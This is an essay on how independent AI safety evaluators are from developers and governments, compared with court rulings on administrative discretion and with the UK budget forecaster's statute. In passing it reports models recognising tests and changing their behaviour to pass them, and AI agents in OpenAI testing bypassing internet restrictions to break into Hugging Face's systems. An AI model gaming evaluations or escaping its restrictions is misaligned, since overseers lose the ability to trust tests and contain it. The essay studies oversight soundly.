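# Independence of AI safety evaluators from developer instructions and executive directives

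## Who evaluates frontier AI, and who could instruct them

An AI safety evaluation assesses whether an AI model could cause serious harm and whether its developer has that danger under control. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models currently available, and they come from a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators typically put a series of questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others test for unwanted behaviour such as lying, and some examine a company's safety procedures instead of a model.

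A verdict is the evaluator's own conclusion from the evidence, for example that a model has crossed a risk threshold. The decision to release the model, delay it or restrict who may use it comes afterwards, and is usually made by somebody else, either a developer or sometimes a government. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for, which thresholds matter and what happens when a model crosses one.

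An evaluator is independent to the degree that nobody else can determine its verdict. No evaluator is free of outside influence, since someone has to decide which risks matter, provide the model and pay the staff. It is hard to say how much of this influence an evaluator can accept before others are determining the verdict.

### Four kinds of evaluator

The people closest to a model work for the company that built it. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes Newton Cheng, who ran the team's cybersecurity tests, launching a thousand copies of a model in late 2024 with instructions to break into simulated targets. Logan Graham, the head of the team, was responsible for determining when a model is too dangerous to release. A manager can reassign staff like these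 or cut a test short, the chief executive can overrule the manager, and the board can overrule the chief executive. At OpenAI, a board committee on safety and security oversees company-wide safety practices, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

Outside organisations also evaluate frontier models. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Others include Apollo Research in Britain and SecureBio, which specialises in what models can do in biology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no authority over their staff, but he runs a company whose models they want to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can come close to dictating terms.

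An embedded evaluator also belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access close to that of an employee. Banking and meat production have similar on-site examiners. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first case in AI to March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Authority is divided between METR, which stays in charge of its employee's work, and the developer, which controls which machines, documents and colleagues that employee can reach.

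Governments also have evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, as it explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. A minister can give orders to AISI, and the commerce secretary and the president can give orders to CAISI. A developer cannot give orders to either body, but it may be able to withhold its models from them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary.

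### From the question to the decision

Before a developer can test whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, someone has to decide what sort of help counts and how much of it puts the model over the threshold. AISI says it aims to define in advance which test results would count as above a threshold. Whoever writes such criteria influences every verdict based on them, and the writer may be the developer, through its safety framework, or a government. Outsiders may not get to read the criteria. Semafor reported that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, but does not plan to publish the details. Without those details, the public could not check a verdict against the framework.

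AISI's methods include automated question sets, sessions in which experts probe the model by hand, and studies that compare people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests can take a few days, and AISI warns against drawing strong claims from them alone. Its most thorough assessments take several weeks. Anyone who can restrict an evaluator to the quick tests, or limit its effort to draw out what the model can do, therefore has some power over the result. A developer's advice on method can also be useful. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests, and an outside team might well learn from a company that has run many of them.

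Developers have the most control over evaluators through access: which version of the model they receive, whether its safeguards are on, which documents and staff they can consult, and how long they can test. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four days. Under the voluntary standard it followed in disclosing this, an independent evaluation is expected to often need at least 20. Nothing in NPR's account suggests that OpenAI told SecureBio what to find, but SecureBio had less evidence to work with. Once testing is under way, a developer could interfere more directly by swapping the model for a newer version or asking the testers to drop a line of enquiry.

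Evaluators have to use judgement to turn test scores into a verdict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. This uncertainty allows a superior to push evaluators towards a particular answer without naming it, for example by asking them to recheck only the borderline results that count against the model.

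Many agreements give the developer the right to redact specified confidential details from the evaluator's report, which can leave readers with a conclusion and little means of checking it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely.

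The release decision is the only stage at which influence from people other than the evaluators is clearly appropriate. An expert on biological risk has no special standing to weigh that risk against the other considerations in a release. OpenAI also separated evaluation from the decision in June 2026, when it proposed that the US government should have to evaluate the most capable models before release but should not decide whether developers may release them, according to CSO Online (2026). In practice, the stages are less separate. Developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test again before they decide, so evaluators may deal repeatedly with people who are waiting for a favourable verdict.

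### Guidance, instructions and directives

General guidance is a policy, standard or criterion for all cases of a kind. A case instruction directs how to run one particular evaluation, what to conclude from it or how to report it. To take invented examples, "Test every model for biological risk with safeguards off" is general guidance. It tells the evaluator to test what a model can do without the refusals its developer built in, and it applies to weak and dangerous models alike, so its author need not have any particular result in mind. "Find that this model is below the threshold" is a case instruction, and an evaluator who obeys it will reach that conclusion regardless of the test results.

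Many directions are harder to classify. "Finish the tests on this model by Friday" concerns a single case and doesn't specify a result, yet it may determine whether the evaluator finds anything. General rules can also raise doubts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This is general guidance in form, since it addresses all assessors and singles out no model. But the company being assessed wrote it, which is perhaps only a reason to read the principles closely.

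An "executive directive" can be an order from a company's leadership, such as a chief executive telling in-house testers to stop early, or an order from the executive branch of government, for instance from a president, a minister or the department that runs a public evaluator. Either kind can contain general guidance or instructions about a particular case, so the term alone does not show whether anyone has interfered with a verdict. Altman can direct OpenAI's own testers but not CAISI's, while the US president can direct CAISI through the Commerce Department but has no comparable authority over METR's staff.

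Independence, meaning that nobody else can dictate or change an evaluator's findings, is easy to confuse with competence and impartiality. A competent evaluator has the skill and means to get the answer right, and an impartial one has no stake in the answer and no bias towards one. A government chemist may be expert and fair but still lack independence if a minister can change the findings. A fierce critic of the industry may be biased even though they take orders from nobody. The field uses the term more loosely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements, but puts a ban on holding the developer's shares under independence. A shareholding gives the evaluator a reason to prefer one verdict but gives nobody the power to order it, so it seems more natural to treat it as a threat to impartiality. METR has disclosed a milder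 pressure of this kind, writing that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents bypassed the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate on site for six days. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. CNBC reported that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, so the investigation illustrates how an evaluator can be unpaid by the developer and still lack the means to answer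 the question.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for slower AI development and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors did. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

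Anthropic was the first to turn its pledge into an arrangement with METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic said its other partnerships, with SecureBio and Accenture, were at an early stage and involved more limited access. Work on METR's November report about the pace of research at Anthropic began well before the October arrangement and was separate from it, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

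OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research is to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. A second, broader METR assessment still awaited agreement on its scope.
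- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

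Judging by the published terms, METR's role at Anthropic is much closer to what Amodei and Altman described in September than anything OpenAI had agreed to by the end of November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord. Under that accord, OpenAI had promised much less than employee-like access.

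## General policy and orders about a single case: the tests courts use

For more than a century, judges have had to decide how far an official who rules on individual cases may follow a policy or a superior before the ruling is no longer the official's own. The disputes concern grants, mining, deportation and the cost of bandages. None involves AI, but the problem has the same structure. A legislature has made one person responsible for a conclusion, other people have views about what it should be, and a court has to decide whose conclusion it was.

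English lawyers distinguish two errors an official can make when following a policy or an order in a particular case: fettering and dictation. Fettering means applying a general policy, even one the official wrote alone, so rigidly that the official no longer considers the individual case. Dictation means reaching a conclusion because someone else, who has no authority to decide the case, ordered it.

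### Policies and closed minds

The House of Lords gave the leading English ruling on fettering in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). An Act of 1966 allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to pay grants towards new industrial plant, normally at 20 per cent of the cost. The Board adopted a rule against grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen's gas cylinders cost about £20 each, and the company had spent over £4 million on them in three years, so roughly £800,000 in grants depended on the rule. The company argued that the Board had no right to bind itself in advance.

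Lord Reid, with whom three of the other four judges simply agreed, began with the wording of the Act. Parliament had provided that the Board "may" make grants but had given no guidance on when to refuse one. Nobody had a right to a grant, and the minister could adopt a limiting rule as long as he acted in good faith and not so unreasonably that he could not really have been exercising a discretion. In an earlier case about the Port of London Authority, Lord Justice Bankes had contrasted a body that adopts a policy but still hears each applicant with one that resolves not to hear applications of a certain kind. Lord Reid accepted this, though he saw no great difference between a policy and a rule, since a department that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He had no objection to that, provided the authority was "always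 willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It did not have to hold an oral hearing. The Board's officials had carefully considered everything British Oxygen sent them, and the court upheld the £25 rule.

This standard is not demanding, since the Board did not have to make an exception or show that it had ever made one. In October 1967, when the case was already in court, the Board wrote to the company that it would feel bound to refuse the grants however the judges interpreted the Act. Even so, Lord Reid thought the minister might change his mind.

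Viscount Dilhorne, who also ruled against the company, doubted whether an authority should have to consider applications that its policy is bound to reject, since people could argue for a change in the policy instead. He thought the Board had been right to make the limit known, because this spared companies the expense of hopeless applications. His doubt is reasonable for grants, since one cheap cylinder is much like another. It is less persuasive where the author of a policy could not foresee the cases. Suppose an evaluator has a rule that a model passes a test if it refuses every dangerous request. The rule may work well until a model learns to recognise tests and refuses only during them. An evaluator who will not listen to something new will then wrongly pass that model.

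In *H Lavender & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, decided the same year, Mr Justice Willis quashed the housing minister's refusal of permission for mining. *Delegation of Functions* (Hutchings, 2016) recounts that the minister's policy was to refuse such permission in certain reserved areas if the agriculture minister objected, as happened with Lavender's application. Mr Justice Willis held that the housing minister had fettered himself so thoroughly that "it was not he who made the decision", although Parliament had made him responsible for it.

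*Lavender* falls between fettering and dictation. Nobody gave the housing minister an order, and the policy was his own, but it effectively let the agriculture minister decide. The housing minister could presumably have properly consulted him or given his views great weight. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake if it adopted a rule never to report a threshold as crossed when the developer's own scientists disagree.

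However, evaluators do rely on each other's work, and English judges have been fairly relaxed about it. The closest case to AI evaluation is probably *Audit Commission v Ealing London Borough Council* (2005), because the public body in it was itself an evaluator. The Audit Commission published ratings of local councils, and it automatically rated a council "weak" if a separate inspectorate, the Commission for Social Care Inspection, had given the council's social services zero stars. Ealing would otherwise have been rated "good", according to Community Care, a publication for social workers. Ealing won in the High Court. According to Cirell and Bennett's *The CPAs Achilles heel*, the judge reasoned that when Parliament entrusts a finding to a body, that body must normally apply its own mind to the questions that determine the finding.

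The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. According to Hutchings, the appeal judges noted that Ealing did not object to the use of the inspectorate's scores, given its expertise. They treated the Audit Commission as having adopted the inspectorate's scoring system as its own. They distinguished *Lavender* because the system was transparent and objective, so the Audit Commission had kept enough oversight of its own ratings. On this reasoning, an AI evaluator may use somebody else's scoring method, even a mechanical one, if it can see how the method works and has chosen to use it. A bare objection from another official is much harder to adopt in this way because there is no method to inspect.

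Hutchings says that courts sometimes require "not a lot" of independent judgement from a body that relies on others, particularly when the question is technical. His examples include the Greater London Council, which licensed cinemas and had never banned a film that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. The Court of Appeal was satisfied because the council's rules allowed it to ban such films. An AI evaluator could meet that standard with a right to disagree that it never used, but readers of its reports would want more than that.

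### The attorney general's list

Joseph Accardi was born in Italy and entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He admitted that the government could deport him, but in 1948 he applied for a suspension of deportation, which the attorney general had discretion to grant to certain long-term residents. The attorney general had delegated this discretion by regulation to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members he appointed and could dismiss at will. The regulations required the Board to exercise its own discretion, but he could have any case referred to him and decide it himself.

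In October 1952, while Accardi's case was pending, the attorney general announced plans to deport certain "unsavory characters". Accardi alleged that a confidential list of a hundred names, including his, had circulated in the immigration service and the Board. The Board rejected his application the following April. In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the US Supreme Court considered whether these allegations, if true, gave him grounds for a new hearing.

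Five of the nine justices thought they did. Justice Tom Clark wrote for them that discretion, if the word means anything, requires its holder to act on their own "understanding and conscience". The attorney general's power to review the Board's decisions would make no sense unless the Board was expected to make its own decisions. So while the regulations remained in force, the attorney general could not "sidestep the Board or dictate its decision in any manner".

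Accardi did not claim that the attorney general had ordered the Board to rule against him. The majority thought it "naive to expect such a heavy-handed way of doing things". For the majority, it was enough that the head of a department had formed a view on a pending case and circulated it among the subordinates who were about to decide that case. Accardi had also offered to prove that the immigration commissioner told his lawyer that nothing could be done because Accardi's name was on the list. The majority objected to the Board's alleged failure to decide for itself and did not consider whether Accardi deserved to stay. The Board could still reject him again, provided it disregarded the list.

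Justice Robert Jackson dissented for the other four justices. He argued that Congress had given the discretion to the attorney general alone, and that the Board was part of the attorney general's own office. An official who "overinfluenced members of his own staff" had done nothing a court could correct and should bear full responsibility. If a subordinate's opinion is only advice, it may indeed be more honest for the superior to take responsibility for the decision than for everyone to pretend that the subordinate made it. But the attorney general could have done that by calling in the case and deciding it under his own name. The majority's ruling barred him only from deciding the case himself while having the Board issue the decision as its own.

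Accardi then had to prove his allegations, and he failed. In the US Supreme Court's *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), the majority upheld a trial judge who had heard eight witnesses and found that the Board had decided freely. A deportation programme had included Accardi, but there had been no list as such. One Board member knew that the programme covered him, another said he might have known, and the chairman and two others learned of it only after the decision. Nobody in the Justice Department had approached any of them about the case. An appeals court had nonetheless found that the attorney general's statements influenced the members unconsciously. The majority dismissed this as "speculation on the effect of subconscious psychological pressures".

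Justice Hugo Black, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter, pointed out that the finding rested almost entirely on the Board members' own denials. He thought it bad practice to question officials about how they reached a decision, and preferred to look at their position. The attorney general could dismiss the Board members at will, and his programme was so prominent in the department that the staff who ran it had to report progress every day. Black could not believe that the programme had not reached the Board members. On the same day that the attorney general's press release called Accardi a racketeer, the Board found that he was considered a person of good moral character but still refused to help him.

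In 1954 the justices recognised that dictation rarely takes the form of an order, but their 1955 ruling made dictation without an order very hard to prove. Members who had quietly given in would probably have testified in the same way as members who had not. The same problem would arise if an AI evaluator's staff were asked whether a chief executive's public enthusiasm for a launch had affected their findings. Black's approach seems better suited to that situation, because outsiders can check who is able to dismiss an evaluator and what the superior announced before the verdict, but not anyone's state of mind.

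### Advice from colleagues

Most influence on people who decide cases is gentler than this. Colleagues offer opinions, and the head of a tribunal (a body that rules on disputes outside the ordinary courts) wants similar cases decided alike. Two rulings of the Supreme Court of Canada, with main opinions by Justice Charles Gonthier, show how far colleagues may go in influencing a case that is still open.

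The first case was *IWA v Consolidated-Bathurst Packaging* (1990). A union complained that an employer had bargained in bad faith by not disclosing its plan to close a plant in Hamilton, Ontario. Three members of the Ontario Labour Relations Board heard the evidence. Before deciding, they discussed a draft decision at a meeting of the full board. The employer lost and objected that board members who had not heard the evidence had helped to decide the case.

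The majority of the Supreme Court allowed the practice. Attendance was voluntary, nobody took a vote or kept minutes, and the colleagues discussed law and policy but left the facts to the three who had heard them. Gonthier accepted that a discussion could change someone's mind. For him the test was whether anyone pressured panel members to decide against their own conscience. The parties also had to get a chance to answer any new argument the colleagues raised. Justice John Sopinka, one of two dissenters, was not satisfied that the employer had been given that chance on the policy questions behind the decision.

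In *Tremblay v Quebec* (1992), the court reached the opposite result. Noémie Tremblay, who lived on social assistance, had asked the province to pay for bandages and dressings. Two members of Quebec's social affairs commission heard her appeal and drafted a decision in her favour. The commission's president disagreed, and the question went to a meeting of the whole commission, where most of those present opposed the draft. One of the two members then changed position, which left them tied. The president had to break the tie, and he ruled against Tremblay.

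The Supreme Court unanimously found the process unfair. The president could call a full meeting even if the members hearing the case did not want one, and the commission took attendance, voted by a show of hands and kept minutes. Members could reasonably feel they had to conform. The president had also made his opinion known before he cast the deciding vote.

A similar distinction would work inside an evaluation organisation. A team that asks colleagues to criticise a draft report, and can ignore what they say, still reaches its own verdict, and the criticism will probably improve the report. If a director can call the team together, take a vote and then settle any disagreement, the verdict is the director's. That may be acceptable if the director has studied the evidence and signs the report, but presenting the verdict as the conclusion of the people who ran the tests would mislead readers.

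### Rules that bind, and guidelines that do not

Guidance can bind a tribunal without destroying its independence, as *Bell Canada v Canadian Telephone Employees Association* (2003) shows. Bell faced complaints that it paid women less than men for work of equal value, and the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal was to hear them. Parliament had given a separate body, the Canadian Human Rights Commission, the power to issue binding guidelines to the tribunal on how the law applied to a class of cases. The commission also appeared before the tribunal as a party. Bell argued that the tribunal could not be independent if one side could write rules the tribunal had to follow.

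The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. It held that the guidelines were a form of law because Parliament had authorised the commission to make them, and that a tribunal, like a judge, remains independent when it applies the law. The court relied on several limits to the commission's power. The commission could write guidelines only for a class of cases, could not use them to influence the outcome of a particular case, and had to publish them. A party such as Bell could ask the tribunal to disregard a guideline that went beyond what Parliament had allowed.

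Statutes bind judges, so binding rules cannot always destroy independence unless no judge is independent. If statutes are an exception, the reason must be who makes them and how, and the objection is then to the source of the rules rather than to their being binding. This does not help AI developers very much. The commission could bind the tribunal despite being a party because a legislature had considered the matter and given it that power. No legislature has asked an AI company to write binding rules for the people who assess its models, although the company's safety framework may contain criteria that work in much the same way.

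When guidelines are not binding, judges look at whether decision-makers really feel free to depart from them. *Thamotharem v Canada* (2007) concerned a guideline issued by the chair of the Immigration and Refugee Board. It said that a board official or the member hearing a refugee claim should normally question the claimant before the claimant's own lawyer did, though members could change the order in exceptional circumstances. Thamotharem, a Tamil from Sri Lanka, argued that the guideline fettered the members' discretion, and a trial judge agreed.

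The Federal Court of Appeal overturned that ruling. Parliament had authorised the chair to issue guidelines, the text allowed exceptions, and the evidence included cases in which members had departed from the usual order. The board also had good reason to want some consistency, because it hears so many claims. Actual departures are stronger evidence of discretion than a clause permitting them. *British Oxygen* required only a willingness to listen, which any organisation can profess. If an evaluator may depart from a developer's criteria "in exceptional circumstances" but has not done so in fifty reports, a reader should suspect that the clause has no practical effect.

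### Quotas, reversal rates and peer review

A superior can also influence verdicts by keeping statistics on the people who decide cases, without issuing a rule about how to decide them. American administrative law judges work for government agencies and rule on disputes between those agencies and the public, such as claims for disability benefits. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration began to review the decisions of judges who awarded benefits unusually often, and those who did not improve faced counselling and possibly discipline.

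The judges' professional association sued. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v Heckler* (1984), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the federal district court in Washington found that the agency's constant attention to award rates had created an atmosphere of tension and unfairness, in which a judge could reasonably have felt pressure to award benefits less often. She ordered no remedy because the agency had by then stopped selecting individual judges based on their award rates. The agency had never told anyone how to decide a case, but it had looked for mistakes mainly among the judges who awarded benefits most often, so a judge who wanted to avoid its scrutiny knew to deny more claims.

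*Nash v Bowen* (1989) concerned the same agency. Simon Nash, an administrative law judge, objected to monthly targets for the number of decisions, to peer review, and to pressure over reversal rates (how often a judge overturned the agency's initial refusal of benefits). The federal appeals court in New York ruled against him. It regarded reasonable targets as a legitimate response to a large backlog. It also approved of peer review, because this aimed to make judges follow the agency's rules and did not interfere with cases they were still deciding. The court said that coercing judges to lower their reversal rates would clearly have infringed their independence, but it accepted the trial court's finding that the agency had not done so.

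The court's distinction between targets for output and targets for outcomes is sound, but output targets are less neutral in AI evaluation than in benefit claims. A rushed benefits judge might err in either direction, but a rushed AI evaluator will mostly err by missing a dangerous capability, because finding one usually takes more work than missing it. A time limit like SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra therefore makes a reassuring report more likely than an alarming one.

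### A working test

The rulings come from three countries and from different bodies of law, and no court has combined them into one test. They do suggest six questions about any guidance that reaches an evaluator:

- Does it apply to all cases of a kind? The commission in *Bell Canada* could make rules for a class of cases but could not aim them at one.
- Did it exist before the case? British Oxygen had a letter stating the £25 limit before the Act came into force. Accardi's application was already pending when the attorney general announced his programme.
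- Is it public? Viscount Dilhorne valued publication because it saved applicants trouble. For an evaluator it has the further benefit that outsiders can compare the verdict with the rule.
- Was its author entitled to make it? Parliament had authorised the guidelines in *Bell Canada* and *Thamotharem*. In *Accardi* the attorney general had given up the right to direct the Board for as long as his own regulations stood.
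- Can the evaluator depart from it for stated reasons, and has anyone ever done so?
- Can the evaluator reach an unwelcome verdict without a penalty? A penalty can be as mild as extra scrutiny that falls only on people who reach one kind of result.

These questions should be weighed together. The guidelines in *Bell Canada* were lawful even though they allowed no departure, so a strong enough answer to the fourth question can outweigh a "no" to the fifth. The reverse is probably also true. A developer has a weak claim to write rules for its own assessor, but the rules do much less harm if the assessor can reject them and explain why in public. It is harder to see what could outweigh a "no" to the first or last question, because guidance aimed at one result, or backed by a penalty for reaching the other, directly affects the verdict even if its author publishes it openly.

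An independent evaluator could accept guidance like this invented instruction, which a developer publishes in January and writes into its contracts with all outside evaluators: "In biology tests, compare people who have the model with people who have only internet search. Report a serious risk if the first group completes twice as many steps. If you think this measure is misleading for a particular model, use another and explain why." The instruction is general and public, and it predates every model it will apply to. Evaluators can depart from it, and we assume the developer pays them the same fee whatever they conclude. Its weakness is that the developer who wrote it would benefit from a high threshold, and "twice as many" may well be too high. But the evaluator can say so in the report, and other scientists can join the argument.

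Suppose an evaluator sends the same developer a draft in June reporting that, in one of several trials, the model helped a volunteer past a step that no one had completed without it. A manager replies: "We are updating our guidance to all evaluators. Treat any result as inconclusive until three separate trials have reproduced it." The manager adds that the company will soon be choosing its partners for next year. The wording is as general as January's, and many scientists would call it good practice to repeat a surprising result. But the manager sent the rule privately, after reading the draft, and hinted at future work in the same message. Although the rule formally covers alarming and reassuring results alike, in practice it affects only the alarming ones, because the reassuring ones were not in dispute.

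The evaluator need not reject the idea because of where it came from. Lord Reid's official should listen to anyone with something new to say, including an interested party. The evaluator could run more trials if there is time, report the original result along with the doubt about it, and adopt the rule for the next model if it seems wise. But if the verdict is to remain its own, the evaluator cannot delete the finding simply because the manager asked.

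### Contracts in place of statutes

The analogy with public law is weaker on enforcement. Lavender could go to court because Parliament had made the housing minister responsible for the decision, and a judge could quash it. A private evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research usually has no such statutory responsibility. Its duties come mostly from its contract with the developer, which can limit its questions, its time and its right to publish in ways that a court would not accept from a minister. No court reviews its conclusions. If an evaluator gives in to the developer, the developer has no reason to complain, and a member of the public who relied on the report will seldom have standing to.

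The decisions also differ in legal effect. Accardi could stay in the country only if the Board decided in his favor. A private evaluator's report may have no legal effect, in which case a judge who found it tainted would have nothing to set aside. Even with public evaluators, it is uncertain whether a court could set aside a report when developers take part voluntarily and the evaluator only gives advice. Some countries have dealt with this in other areas of government through statutes that let a minister set an office's task but not its methods.

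Without a statute, the parties would have to write the protection into a contract. *Accardi* offers a partial model, because the attorney general was bound by a rule he had issued himself and could have repealed. A developer could similarly promise that the evaluator alone decides what its report concludes, and that the company will send any new guidance to all its evaluators at the same time and in public. But Accardi could ask a court to hold the attorney general to his own regulations. Under an ordinary contract, only the evaluator could enforce the developer's promise, and it would have to sue the company it depends on for access to the next model.

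## Laws that let a minister set the task but not the method

A legislature can protect an official's independence in the statute that creates the office, whereas courts usually examine it after a decision has gone against somebody. Britain has done this for its public finance forecasters, the European Union for energy regulators, and Canada for federal prosecutors, each with a different safeguard.

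### Britain's budget forecasters

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the British economy and public finances and assesses whether the government is likely to meet its targets for borrowing and debt. Its relationship with the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, is a lot like an AI evaluator's with a developer. The Treasury shapes the policies under assessment, sets the targets, holds much of the information the OBR needs and pays its costs. The Treasury also benefits from a rosier forecast, which lets its head, the chancellor of the exchequer, spend more without appearing to miss a target.

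Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has "complete discretion in the performance of its duty", subject to a few conditions. It must follow any guidance in the Treasury's Charter for Budget Responsibility, but the Charter "must not make provision about the methods" by which the OBR produces its forecasts and assessments. To change the guidance, the Treasury must publish a draft at least 28 days before laying the new Charter before Parliament, and the House of Commons must then approve it. A chancellor who has just seen an unwelcome forecast therefore cannot quietly change the guidance before the forecast is published.

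HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026) leaves many decisions to the government. The main target is that revenue must at least cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30, and a second target requires debt to be falling as a share of the economy. The Charter lists the figures that every forecast must contain and requires forecasts to look at least five years ahead, while the chancellor picks the dates. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) should not comment on whether a policy is good. Within these limits, it chooses its methodology, makes the judgements, decides what else to publish and can start its own research.

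Those judgements can matter a great deal to a chancellor. Before the November 2025 Budget, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) said the OBR's productivity forecast would be crucial in determining how far the chancellor would have to raise taxes or cut spending. In March the OBR had been more optimistic about growth than every independent forecaster the Treasury surveyed, and many people expected a downgrade. If the Treasury could prescribe methods, it could have told the OBR to assume a recovery in productivity, which would have reduced, on paper, the tax rises or spending cuts needed.

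In places the boundary between task and method is less clear. The government caps some welfare spending, and when the OBR checks spending against the cap, it must ignore the effects of changes in inflation since the government set it. The Treasury defines what counts as a change in inflation, so it controls part of the calculation, and its definition could decide whether the government has breached the cap. One could still call the definition part of the target, since it clarifies which increases the cap is meant to cover.

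The government also produces the first estimate of what each new policy will cost or raise. The OBR then reports whether it agrees, disagrees or has had too little time or information to judge. An AI evaluator as short of time as SecureBio was with GPT-6 Astra should likewise be free to report that it could not reach a verdict.

### Assuming that the government keeps its word

The 2011 Act requires the OBR to have regard to government policies and forbids it to consider "what the effect of any alternative policies would be". Under the Charter, the government explains its policies to the OBR so the OBR does not have to interpret them or make assumptions about them. These rules probably protect both the government and the OBR. Forecasters who published their view of an opposition party's plans, or predicted that the chancellor would abandon a policy, would soon be taking part in politics.

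An assumption of this kind can still influence the result. Suppose a government announces a rise in air passenger tax that would take effect in three years and raise £4 billion a year, although its predecessors cancelled the same rise every year for a decade. The OBR assumes the rise will happen and forecasts a surplus of £3 billion in the target year. Without the rise, there would be a deficit of £1 billion. The government has met its target on paper with a tax that few people expect it to collect, without interfering with the OBR's methods.

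The law deals with this mainly by requiring every OBR report to explain the main assumptions and risks. The OBR could print the £4 billion figure next to the £3 billion one so that readers can see the difference, but the ban on considering alternative policies would probably stop it from publishing a second forecast without the tax. It can still make some judgements of its own. It may judge that departments will overspend their budgets, and in its long-term projections it chooses its own assumptions where the government has not yet set a policy.

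The OBR's verdict is therefore that the government will meet its target if it does what it has announced. A conditional verdict like this is acceptable as long as readers know the condition. A developer might similarly ask an evaluator to assume that a planned safeguard will be working on release day. The evaluator could honestly accept this if its report stated the assumption prominently and showed how the verdict would change without it, which is more than British law seems to let the OBR do.

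### Who decides when to ask

A chancellor who controls the dates of forecasts could avoid an assessment by not asking for one. Parliament closed most of this gap in 2024. If a minister now announces measures worth at least 1 per cent of GDP that no OBR forecast has covered, the OBR must notify a committee of MPs and produce its own estimate of the cost. The rule does not apply to emergency measures that will end within two years, but the Treasury must explain why it considers the situation an emergency, and the OBR can still report if it reasonably disagrees.

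In 2026 the government changed the OBR's task, requiring only one assessment a year of progress against the targets instead of at least two. According to a written statement in Hansard's *Tuesday 27th January 2026*, the government was responding to a recommendation from the International Monetary Fund and wanted to hold only one major round of tax and spending decisions a year. In the Commons debate on the new Charter, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a minister presented the change as no loss to transparency. That is mostly fair, because the change was public and went through Parliament, and the OBR must still publish two forecasts a year with the figures anyone would need to judge progress. Still, the government chose how often the OBR had to assess its progress, and the ban on prescribing methods did not prevent that.

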